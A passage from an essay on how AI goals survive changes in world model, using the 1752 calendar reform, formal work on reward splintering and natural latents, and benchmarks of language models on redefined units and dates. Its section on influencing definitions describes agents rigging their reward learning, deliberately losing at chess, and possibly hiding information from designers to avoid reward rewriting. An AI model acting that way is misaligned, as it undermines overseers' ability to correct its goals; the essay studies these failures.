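for every new environment e that has an old counterpart. Usually many functions pass this test, and they can disagree about environments that the old model did not cover.

For example, people might train a robot on red cubes and blue eggs and reward it for picking out the red cubes. Counting red things and counting cubes give the same reward throughout training. The robot then meets something like the "red, dark, furred egg" from Armstrong's *“Generalised” models*, which deserves a reward by colour but not by shape. Armstrong would have the robot notice the disagreement and become cautious or ask a person. The near-tie in De Blanc's φ, which splits the middle location 0.503 to 0.496, is a similar warning, but U∘φ loses it by averaging the two possibilities.

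An agent can miss the ambiguity if it changes its model in small steps. Suppose the robot records only colour at first. It leaves the training room for a world where colour and shape vary independently, and keeps counting red things. Later it starts to record shape as well, and still counts red things. Neither step seems to involve a choice, but comparing the final model directly with the training room would show that the reward could just as well have been for cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the original training, not just the previous model.

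Armstrong acknowledges a gap in the definition. For any reward function, someone can invent a faithful rival that differs over one particular object, such as "count red cubes except this one". If such rivals counted, every goal would splinter all the time. He excludes them by considering only "natural" and simple extensions, so the definition depends heavily on naturalness, for which he has no exact measure.

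When several natural extensions remain, *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests choosing among them using people's preferences about their own preferences, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. If these are ambiguous too, Armstrong would accept a conservative mix of the extensions. This seems sensible when the extensions mostly agree. But they might conflict outright for a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist of the 1980s (another of Armstrong's examples) after Yugoslavia broke up, and a compromise could then leave out most of what that person cared about.

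### The pointers problem

John Wentworth points out that the wrong or outdated model may belong to the people an artificial agent is supposed to help, rather than to the agent, as it has so far. His 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, such as trees and other people's happiness, and hardly at all on raw sensations. A latent variable is something a model infers rather than observes directly.

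People also care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. Somebody whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be living happily, even if no news will ever come. An AI that learned values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds could get this badly wrong. People would rank a world low if they noticed mass graves in its news reports, so the AI might learn to prefer worlds where massacres stay out of the news.

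The problem is to work out which things in the world the variables in a person's model stand for, and some may not stand for anything. Wentworth's example is a person who cares about the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts this person's model will make bad predictions, but a better model has no ghosts in it, which leaves part of the person's goal undefined.

In a January 2021 reply, also called *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski doubts that the AI should always look for the best available translation, because even the best one may be poor. Demski's example is depression. People speak of it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. If an AI understood all the links between the symptoms but had no single variable for depression, it should neither just persuade people that they were cured nor go back to their cruder model.

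Demski would let the people being helped decide what counts as a better understanding. A person can come to trust a psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own without being able to follow the theory behind it. Similarly, the AI should use models that people believe track the things they care about. People should judge these models by whether they think the AI's estimates follow the truth, because an AI that only had to match people's own estimates could do so by deceiving them.

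This gives the decision to the people with the most at stake, but it depends on their judging the AI well, and Demski recognises that manipulation remains a separate problem. In some cases they would not trust their own judgement either. Someone whose whole morality rested on pleasing ancestors' ghosts, and who stopped believing in them, might keep the old rules, drop every rule the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which ones were worth keeping. Demski thinks such a person would want help thinking it through, and would not want an AI to treat their first reaction as final.

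### Natural latents

Wentworth was more hopeful about concepts like "tree". Examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could notice the pattern. In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell present a theorem about when two models must share a concept. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. If Alice is an agent before a change of model and Bob is the same agent afterwards, that function is a translation map from the new model to the old, like φ.

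Both agents' variables must satisfy a condition called mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates if it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The second condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

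A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, for example, anyone can find the temperature from either of two well-separated regions, and once they know it, the motion of the molecules in one region gives practically no information about the other. This may help explain why physicists could carry temperature over into quantum theory.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she has her guarantee. Given any value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, because Bob's variable mediates between them. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still be equal, since each gives the value of Alice's variable. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

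The redundancy condition cannot be weakened. Bob might use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because each trivially mediates between the two. For Alice to be safe in both cases, her variable must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what the condition requires.

Real variables rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. If it is ε₁ for mediation and at most ε₂ for redundancy, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

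One worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error ε₁ is zero. The two majorities nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. An agent that describes the coin by its bias can therefore infer Carol's "mostly heads" or "mostly tails" with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

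The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, which limits how far it applies to an ontological crisis, because an agent usually adopts a new model after the old one has made a wrong prediction. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that three steps from the left end lead to the right end, and the new one predicts four. The theorem can't connect the two models through observations they disagree on. Wentworth and Lorell therefore claim only that a scientist's natural latents will carry over where the old theory predicted correctly. The theorem also requires the agents to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts.

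Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be determined with certainty from either part alone, and the parts must have nothing else in common. If depression is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, there may be no single variable that both explains the links between them and can be inferred from each. If a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but doesn't provide one, so the agents still have to find out which of their words refer to the latent.

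The theorem also leaves out some of what made Wentworth's earlier problem hard. An observer must be able to work out a natural latent from either of two observable parts of the world. But the happiness of a friend who disappeared ten years ago may have left no trace in anything the person who cares about it will ever observe.

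## Testing the formal methods on the calendar cases

In September 1752, anyone with an almanac could translate exactly between the old dates and the new ones. This makes the calendar a useful test of de Blanc's method, because a failure can't come from a poor match between the two models. De Blanc did not try his method on a calendar, so the model below and its conclusions are this report's own.

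### A model of September 1752

Each model covers the natural days from 2 September, which is day 0, to day 40. The agent's only action is to wait, which takes it to the next day, except on day 40, where it stays. For now, the agent sees nothing that distinguishes one day from another. The old and new models have the same days in the same order and differ only in the dates attached to them.

| Natural day | Old date | New date |
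|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 September | 2 September |
| 1 | 3 September | 14 September |
| 8 | 10 September | 21 September |
| 16 | 18 September | 29 September |
| 27 | 29 September | 10 October |
| 40 | 12 October | 23 October |

Suppose the goal is to pay the farmer's debt on the right day. In the old model, the utility function U gives 1 to day 27 and 0 to every other day.

The translation map φ has to depend on how the states connect, not on their labels. Day 40 is the only day that leads to itself, day 39 is the only other day that leads to day 40, and so on back to day 0. The only perfect match therefore pairs each natural day with itself, which reduces the total that de Blanc minimises to zero. The translated goal still gives 1 to day 27, so the farmer pays on 10 October, as section 6 of the Act required. Because φ doesn't use dates, it treats a bond due on the missing 10 September in the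 same way, mapping it to day 8, now 21 September.

Now suppose the goal is to observe the feast of St Michael, which also fell on 29 September. In the old model this goal assigns 1 to day 27 and 0 to every other day, so the map puts the feast on 10 October. Section 3 of the Act put it on the new 29 September, which is day 16. The map misdates town elections and most courts in the same way.

A better map would fail too, because the debt and the feast have the same utility function U before the reform, so U∘φ is the same for both whatever φ is. Parliament put them eleven days apart, which no method that starts only from U and the two models could have done. No φ could have produced the Treasury's plan to keep the dates and reduce the payments either, because the states don't include amounts.

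### Bells and almanacs

A defender of the method could answer that this model leaves out the people. The rule about labels concerns the marks a programmer puts on states, such as "location 4", which nobody in the corridor can see. But people in 1752 looked up the date to know when to ring bells, open courts and elect mayors. A model that includes these people has to predict what they will do, and because that depends on the date, the date becomes part of the model's structure.

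Suppose, then, that the agent can hear whether the church bells are ringing for St Michael. In the old model they ring on day 27 and in the new one on day 16, so the models no longer match perfectly and φ has to compromise. To keep the sums short, let φ and its companion φ⁻¹ pair every other day with itself, and give days 16 and 27 a probability p of corresponding to each other instead. Four predictions about the bells then come true with probability p, and eight predictions about which day follows which come true with probability 1 − p. The total divergence is

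−4 log p − 8 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 1/3. The translated goal is worth 2/3 on 10 October and 1/3 on the new 29 September, so the agent still goes to church on the wrong day.

The figure of 1/3 also depends on the number of actions available to the agent, which has nothing to do with feasts. This is because the total includes a separate divergence for each action. If the agent could either rest or work, and the day passed the same way in both cases, there would be sixteen predictions about the order of days instead of eight, and p would fall to 1/5.

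An almanac causes more trouble than the bells because it lets the agent read the date directly. The old model predicts the reading "3 September" on day 1, but the new model never produces that reading. The divergence is then infinite for every possible map, so the method can't rank the maps.

Adding more bells, courts and elections to the model would eventually lead the agent to handle the feast correctly. A map that pairs each date with the same date in the other calendar predicts all of these events correctly and goes wrong only around the missing days and at the end of the model, so with enough dated events it would beat the map that pairs natural days. But the agent would then use the same map for the debt, and the farmer would have to pay eleven days early.

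The defender is right that names can be part of the structure, but the debt and the feast still need different treatment. One way is to describe each state by both its natural day and its date.

| State | Value for the debt | Value for the feast |
|---|---|---|
| Day 27, called 29 September | 1 | 1 |
| Day 27, called 10 October | 1 | 0 |
| Day 16, called 29 September | 0 | 1 |

An agent with this table doesn't need a translation map. But only the first row describes anything people expected before the reform, and somebody has to fill in the other two. Parliament did this for one class of obligation after another, using reasons such as the time a tenant needs to earn the rent. A utility function that records only "1 on day 27" omits those reasons.

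### "29 September" as a name and as a description

The debt and the feast use the same date in two ways that philosophers of language have studied. Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same object in every possible situation where it picks out anything. "Nixon" is rigid but "the President of the U.S. in 1970" is not, because Hubert Humphrey might have been President in 1970 but could not have been Nixon.

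On the fixed reading, the "29 September 1752" in the farmer's bond works like a name and refers to day 27 no matter what people later call that day. On the updating reading, it works like the description "the day that the calendar in force calls 29 September", which refers to day 27 before the reform and day 16 after it.

Most of Kripke's examples concern what might have happened, while the calendar case concerns a change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* describes a version of the idea that covers change over time. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus, refers to Venus at all times. "The brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" usually refers to Venus too, but not while a brighter comet is passing.

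The fixed reading can be right even though the parties could pick out the day only by using the calendar. Kripke makes a similar point about the metre. Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a particular stick at a particular moment. The definition fixes which length "one metre" refers to, but the phrase doesn't mean "the length of that stick". The same person can sensibly add that the stick would have been longer than a metre if somebody had heated it. In the same way, the farmer and the lender could use the Julian calendar to pick out a day and then talk about that day under any calendar. Somebody could sensibly have said in 1751 that "next year the 29th of September will be called the 10th of October".

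Both readings are coherent, but the distinction doesn't show which one a given person meant. Kripke thinks proper names are rigid, but a date is harder to classify because it is partly a name and partly a description of a place in a sequence.

American judges have a default rule that makes a similar distinction between references in statutes. According to Hartnett, this "reference canon" treats a reference to a specific law as fixed and a reference to the general law on a subject as updating. If Parliament had applied such a rule to dates, it would probably have treated "29 September" as specific in every case, and the courts and feasts would have stayed on their natural days with the rents. The canon is also controversial where it applies. The majority relied on it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown* decision about drug schedules, but the dissent denied that even the words "same as" always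 call for current law. It cited a 1944 New York case in which the judges kept to the older law because the legislature had not contemplated later changes.

### Influencing the definition

An agent whose goal contains an updating reference can do better either by changing the world or by changing the definition. In ancient Rome, officials held office for a year, and priests called pontiffs decided how long the year was. They could insert an extra month of 22 or 23 days to keep the calendar in step with the sun. Censorinus's *De Die Natali* (AD 238, English translation 1900) reports that most pontiffs used this power to help friends and harm enemies. A magistrate might lose his post early or keep it longer, and a tax farmer, who had bought the right to collect taxes, might gain or lose money. Adding 22 days to the usual 355 made a term about 6 per cent longer.

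Julius Caesar made one year last 445 days to correct the calendar's accumulated error, then replaced the pontiffs' judgement with a fixed rule that added a day every four years. Censorinus wrote almost three centuries later and names no particular tax farmer, so his account is better evidence that the incentive existed than of how often anyone acted on it.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this incentive in agents that learn their goals while they act. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each complete sequence of actions and observations. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever a parent recommends. The banker's reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives a reward of 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father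 will say "doctor".

If asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, the child still accepts the penalty to be given an easier goal, because asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1. Yet asking her is worse whichever goal is right. The child gets 9 instead of 10 if the right goal is banking, and 0 instead of 1 if it is medicine.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the average reward function it expects to learn, and *unriggable* otherwise. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice like the child's, which is certain to leave it worse off by every candidate goal.

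An agent can still abuse an unriggable process. In one example, a coin flip determines whether the agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can choose to reverse the goal, so that it wants its side to lose. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the goal.

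*Uninfluenceable* is a stricter condition, which rules this out. The right reward function R must depend only on facts about the environment μ that the agent can discover but not alter. After a history h of actions and observations, the agent's beliefs about its goal are

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all the environments it considers possible. Asking a parent then works like taking a measurement. In the career example, the process is uninfluenceable if both parents are sure to agree and the child just doesn't know what they will say.

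Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a parent at each side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct and compared an ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Its score on the correct goal | Score of the other agent |
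|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Goes to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The middle row shows a fault that could easily affect an agent with an updating reference. The agent knows what the answer would be, but its goal changes only when it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. Debtors whose due dates changed only when they read the new almanac would have a similar reason not to read it.

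#### An envelope and the Act

To show how to remove an agent's influence over its goal, Armstrong and colleagues imagine the goal written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to follow what somebody wrote there an hour ago can't affect its goal. An agent told to follow what the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own message. A third agent is told to follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still put a message in the envelope, but it can't learn from that message what would otherwise have been there.

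Section 6 of the Act, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, is also based on what would have happened otherwise, but it leaves out the whole reform, while the envelope test leaves out only the agent's influence. Under the envelope test, an agent that had to keep St Michael's Day could follow a calendar reform that Parliament would have passed anyway, and ignore one that Parliament passed because the agent had lobbied for it.

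That is the better rule for feasts and courts, which ought to follow real reforms, but it is much harder to apply than the test in section 6. Somebody has to work out what Parliament would have done without a particular lobbyist, and the agent may know more about its own influence than anyone checking its answer does.

A fixed reference doesn't remove every reason to interfere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an agent as having an incentive to influence people towards a given reward function if that function is the most likely final result whenever the agent acts optimally, but not when the agent leaves things alone. The definition also covers agents that pursue a single fixed reward function. A farmer whose debt is certainly due on 10 October would still benefit if Parliament moved the cattle fair to an earlier day, because he could sell his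 cattle in time to pay.

Both methods of protecting a definition also make it harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so its designers must settle a great deal in advance. Parliament had expert drafters but still had to amend its Act over town elections, Easter rents and herring boats. An agent bound to the first version would have been safe from lobbying, but would have had no lawful day for some elections in 1752. I would accept some risk of influence to keep such repairs possible, at least while people can see who is asking for them.

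The instruction can become unclear too. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to define "parent" and "says" before an agent's goal can depend on what a parent says. If these terms have no clear meaning in the agent's new world model, the ontological crisis affects the method of learning the goal instead of the goal itself.

### Goals as incomplete contracts

The main argument for applying the legal record to artificial agents is that their goals have gaps for the same reasons contracts do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from a complete contract, which would say what to do in every possible circumstance. Hardly anyone can write one, because people fail to foresee events, careful drafting costs money, and a court may be unable to verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately and expect a judge with better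 information to fill it later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for most of the same reasons that contracts are, so designers should plan for gaps and not treat them all as mistakes. The gap in the farmer's bond was an innocent one. In 1750 it would have been strange to ask for a clause about calendar reform, though two years later such a clause would have settled the due date.

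Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate how people fill gaps in a contract with a worker who earns a sum for each box carried across a room. The contract doesn't mention the vase that stands in the way, but the worker walks around it. The worker expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Adding the rule "don't break vases" would help in that room, but it could be the wrong rule if the boxes held medical equipment that someone needed urgently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots to predict which actions a community would condemn in the circumstances, and to count those actions against the reward.

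This could do what φ can't. A person deciding when to pay rent and when to go to church for St Michael draws on knowledge of what rents and feasts are for and what the neighbours expect. The English judges who filled the gap left by LIBOR similarly relied on the purpose of the dividend clause. An agent could also learn from the many worked examples in the record, in which payments and ages usually kept their natural days and public meetings kept their dates.

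Those examples would only partly help an agent, because communities disagree. At Ripley in 1753, the publican wanted the horse fair on a different day from most of the foal dealers. An agent trying to predict which day local people would condemn would have found that each day had some people against it. It would also have had trouble learning any principle from the Act's unexplained exception for the Scottish courts.

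The comparison also assumes that the agent wants to fill gaps fairly. Human workers have interests of their own, which penalties and shame help to restrain. An artificial agent starts with no such interests, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a conflict arises as soon as its stated reward differs from what its designer wants. An agent that expects its designer to rewrite the reward might even hide information to prevent this. The landlords who charged twice for eleven days used a gap to their advantage even though they had courts and neighbours to worry about. I think the contract comparison explains well why gaps occur and what kind of knowledge can fill them, but I don't see it as a reason to expect an agent to use that knowledge well.

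### What the reformers had and an agent may lack

Parliament knew the conversion before it wrote the Act, but an agent's designers usually can't know how the agent will later describe the world. Pärnpuu treats this unpredictability as part of what makes the ontological problem hard. De Blanc suggests that programmers could list many possible models and translate the goal into each one before switching the agent on. That would also prevent the agent from influencing the translation, but it works only if the list includes the model the agent eventually adopts.

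This is a serious objection to using the Act as a guide to finding a translation, because the drafters never had to find one and their work contains no technique for it. But the objection doesn't apply to the choice between a natural day and a date. In the September model, the map is perfect and the feast still goes to the wrong day. An agent that solved the whole translation problem would still face the choice that Parliament faced, and the record can help with that choice. The end of LIBOR is also a partial exception, since lawyers kept contracts going without an exact conversion, although some money changed hands as a result.

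Parliament also announced the change well ahead, so people had time to prepare and to point out mistakes. When a government redefines a date or a rate, an agent can read the announcement, and the experience of earlier reforms applies fairly directly. But an agent that discovers in the middle of a task that its picture of physics was wrong gives nobody any warning, and may not notice that its goal has changed. Its designers could build in a delay to compare what the old and new models recommend, though the comparison would itself need some translation between the models.

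Finally, people who disagreed about the Act could go to court, though this safeguard was weaker in practice than it sounds. English judges did not decide what "Michaelmas" meant in a written lease until 1809, and the Colchester squatters were in no position to sue over their trampled corn. Still, a tenant who had paid too much rent could in principle get the money back, and a ruling in one case helped other people settle theirs. An agent could ask its designers for a ruling and would probably get one much faster. But it would have to recognise that the question was open and stop before doing anything that a later ruling couldn't undo. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need specialised legal institutions to settle such doubts.

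## Experiments on language models given redefined units and dates

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, already work as agents, so researchers can test what they do when a definition changes. Most experiments so far are fairly simple tests in which a researcher tells a model that a familiar symbol, unit or word has a new meaning, then checks whether the model's next answer uses that meaning.

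### The Redefine task

The best-known test came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. One of them, Redefine, has 1,244 questions with two possible answers each. A typical prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for the first digit of π, so the right answer is 4 and the tempting one is 3. People who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the answer key every time.

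In every series of models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives exact scores for four sizes of Google's PaLM, with size measured in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
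|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| One solved example first | 64.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| One solved example with its reasoning | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.8% | 71.4% |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned the usual meanings more firmly and so relied less on the prompt. That fits the first row, but one solved example raised the largest model's score by 25 points, so that model could evidently apply many of the new definitions once an example showed that this was the task.

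The same pattern appeared with programming code. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) tested models on Python code in which one line swaps the names of two standard functions, one that prints text and one that measures its length. Larger models were more likely to keep using the names with their original meanings.

### The Earth's surface when π is −10

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, tested 19 models on harder questions. They redefined 15 constants and 16 units of measurement. For example, they told a model that a minute has 100 seconds and asked how many seconds are in two minutes. They called an answer "anchored" if it would have been right before the redefinition.

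The next table counts anchored answers from three sizes of Meta's Llama model, out of 15 questions in each cell. The prompts replaced each constant with a very different one, such as π with Planck's constant, and the models answered in their own words.

| Question | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as the first digit | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| One calculation | 4 | 2 | 1 |
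| Several steps | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Larger Llama models therefore kept to the familiar value more often on the hardest questions, but less often on those with one calculation. When the hardest questions came with a choice of answers, the counts rose to 3, 11 and 14. Part of the increase with model size may reflect knowledge, because the smallest model got 8 of the hardest questions right before any redefinition and the largest got 11, so the largest had more ordinary answers to fall back on.

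In about half the models, solved examples reduced anchoring the most. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, and neither did the extended thinking mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Redefining units caused less anchoring than redefining constants, but anchoring on units still rose with model size.

Some of the anchored answers are arguably right, however. One of the hardest questions asks for the Earth's surface area, and one version of the prompt sets π to −10, so the usual formula gives about −1.6 billion square kilometres. A model that answers 510 million counts as anchored, even though giving π a new value doesn't change the size of the Earth.

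Another question is about a runner who covers 170 metres a minute and has 42 kilometres to go. If a minute is redefined as 100 seconds, the expected answer is about 24,700 seconds. But if somebody timed the runner before the redefinition, the run still takes about 14,800 seconds. The farmer's bond has the same ambiguity, and the scoring accepts only the updating reading.

### Current models

The best current models make few errors on Redefine. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, reran all 1,244 questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8 per cent of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent. When the redefinition was removed, both OpenAI models used the usual meaning about 98 per cent of the time, so they had been responding to the instruction.

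Models handle numbers in pictures even less well. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) reports on eight models that answer questions about images. All eight adjusted their answers only partly when the researchers changed the length scale supplied with a scene. In four of them, a tenfold increase in the scale typically changed the answer about fivefold.

A later sentence can also undo a redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested 870 pairs of words on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model from 2024. For instance, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse" and asked it to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". The instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word from 0 to 59 per cent. Adding one ordinary sentence about a mouse before the question made "mouse" the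 more likely answer again. Nobody has shown that the largest models do this too, but an agent working through a calendar reform would still have plenty of letters and contracts in its files that follow the old usage.

Wu and Xiao also tested models without giving them the definitions. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, gave some common words new meanings, and asked multiple-choice questions that depended on them. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5 per cent of the questions about redefined words wrong, compared with 4.2 per cent of those about words used in their usual sense. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44.2 and 14.8 per cent wrong.

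One example comes from a real contract that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked about a similar name that was not on the list, GPT-5.6 Terra answered incorrectly, then correctly after seeing the definition. Nothing prompts the reader to check what "Trademarks" means, as with the date 29 September in 1752.

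Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash again was a poor way to find such errors. It got 229 of the invented-vocabulary questions wrong at first, and on 93 of these it repeated the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. For redefined common words, its stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better than chance. Supplying the source's definition raised its accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent, but a definition the model wrote from its own knowledge raised it only to 71.

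Errors on contract questions were harder to fix. Definitions corrected 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to these questions but made 83 right answers wrong. Models wrote most of the questions and answer keys, and when one of the researchers checked 27 of the more doubtful ones, 14 were invalid or unsupported by the source.

### Converting dates

A model also needs to be able to convert dates between calendars. *SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tests this with the Gregorian, Chinese, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Indian Shaka calendars. A question in its format would be "Today's date on the Gregorian calendar is 1 July 2025. What is the Persian calendar date ten days later?" (20 Tir 1404). Miao and colleagues generated 37,380 questions for dates from 1960 to 2060.

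Six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 34.5 per cent accuracy. They did worse on future dates, and worse when converting into the Gregorian calendar than out of it. The average may overstate their ability, because the correct answer to every yes-or-no question was "yes".

Access to a date converter helped far more than extra reasoning. OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 59.29 per cent, and GPT-4o with web search scored 43.69 per cent. GPT-4o scored 95.31 per cent when it could write a short program that called a date converter. These models are now old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models, but giving a model a converter is still a good remedy.

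*Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and models trained mainly on Japanese converted Gregorian years to Japanese era years almost perfectly, such as 1992 to Heisei 4. Within an era, this only requires subtracting a fixed number.

### Rules that change during the work

In all these tests the model answers a question and stops. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to living through a reform. The test, ReScopeBench, gives an agent a series of 16 to 32 tasks in each of 18 simulated applications, such as railway ticketing and medical appointments. The agent keeps notes from one task to the next. At 26 points the researchers change a rule, a location, a tool or something similar without announcing it.

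For example, if the delivery folder moves but the delivery policy stays the same, the agent should correct the folder in its notes and keep the policy.

GPT-6 Astra scored 77.5 out of 100 with notes and 25.9 without. But agents were slow to correct the notes. After the first task that a change affected, Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the 20 models, had recorded only 37.63 per cent of the necessary updates, and GPT-6 Astra had recorded 29.37 per cent.

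Huang and colleagues also followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been correct before the change. Over the first four affected tasks, the share of replacement information in the notes rose from 21 to 65 per cent, while 88 to 91 per cent of the information that was still valid survived. So agents mostly kept valid information, and erred by leaving old entries in place. Some of the delay in updating was unavoidable, because a task doesn't always reveal everything that has changed.

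Unlike Redefine, ReScopeBench distinguishes between facts that have changed and facts that haven't. But each fact in ReScopeBench has one correct current value, and an agent that always records that value gets full marks. After a calendar reform, an agent must also decide whether the new value should apply to an earlier promise. An agent with a perfect score on Redefine could learn that 29 September now refers to an earlier day, apply this to every entry in its diary, and demand the farmer's money eleven days too soon.

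### An experiment on purposes

Researchers could test whether an agent preserves the purpose of a commitment by giving it a mixed set of obligations, changing the calendar midway, and scoring how it handles each obligation against a purpose stated at the start. The country and its months should be invented, so that the agent can't just repeat what Parliament did in 1750. For example, the months could have 30 days, and the reform could skip nine dates, all before the 29th of the current month.

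The obligations should come in pairs that share a date and an action but differ in purpose.

| Obligation | Stated purpose | Right day after the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Collect rent on the 29th | The tenant needs the full term to earn it | The old natural day, now the 8th of the next month |
| Collect rent on the 29th | The landlord owes a tax that day, and the tax office is keeping its dates | The new 29th |
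| Open the market on the 29th | The fruit will be ripe by then | The old natural day, now the 8th of the next month |
| Open the market on the 29th | Buyers come for a public holiday, which is keeping its date | The new 29th |

An agent that has learned "rents keep their natural day" from history would get only one of the two rents right. With 20 such pairs, an agent that moved every obligation to the new dates, or kept every one on its natural day, would get 20 of the 40 obligations right. Researchers should therefore count a pair only when the agent gets both halves right. Both policies then score zero, and an agent that tossed a coin for each obligation would average five pairs. It would get twelve or more pairs right only about once in a thousand runs.

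The agent should have a date converter, so that arithmetic errors aren't mistaken for misunderstandings of an obligation's purpose. Before the main test, it should complete the same obligations with no reform, to check that it can do the work.

Researchers could then compare three versions of the reform. In the first, an official notice gives the new dates and says what happens to each existing obligation. This mainly tests whether the agent follows instructions, as Redefine does. In the second, the notice gives only the new dates, so the agent has to work out what happens to each obligation from its purpose. In the third, there is no notice, and the agent has to notice the new dates on incoming letters. If an agent does well in the second version but badly in the third, it has trouble noticing the change rather than deciding how to respond to it.

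A few of the obligations should have purposes that don't determine what to do after the redefinition, so that the right action is to ask. Experiments could test this with the setup from *Δτ-Bench* (2026), a test of agents whose tools change, in which a second language model plays the customer. This model has a private handbook that includes the customer's full intentions and motives, and it gives details when the agent asks. The score should also count unnecessary questions against the agent, or it could do well by asking about everything.

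The hardest part would be writing a fair answer key. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) points out that existing tests specify what an agent should achieve but rarely which changes to its surroundings leave the task the same. Before any agent runs, several people should independently decide the right day for each obligation. If they disagree about one, the key should list it among the obligations the agent ought to ask about.

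Models could also guess answers from the wording. In Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies, choosing the option that shared the most words with the supplied definition gave the right answer 69 per cent of the time. Running the pairs again with the purposes deleted would reveal this problem, because models should then be unable to tell the two halves of each pair apart.

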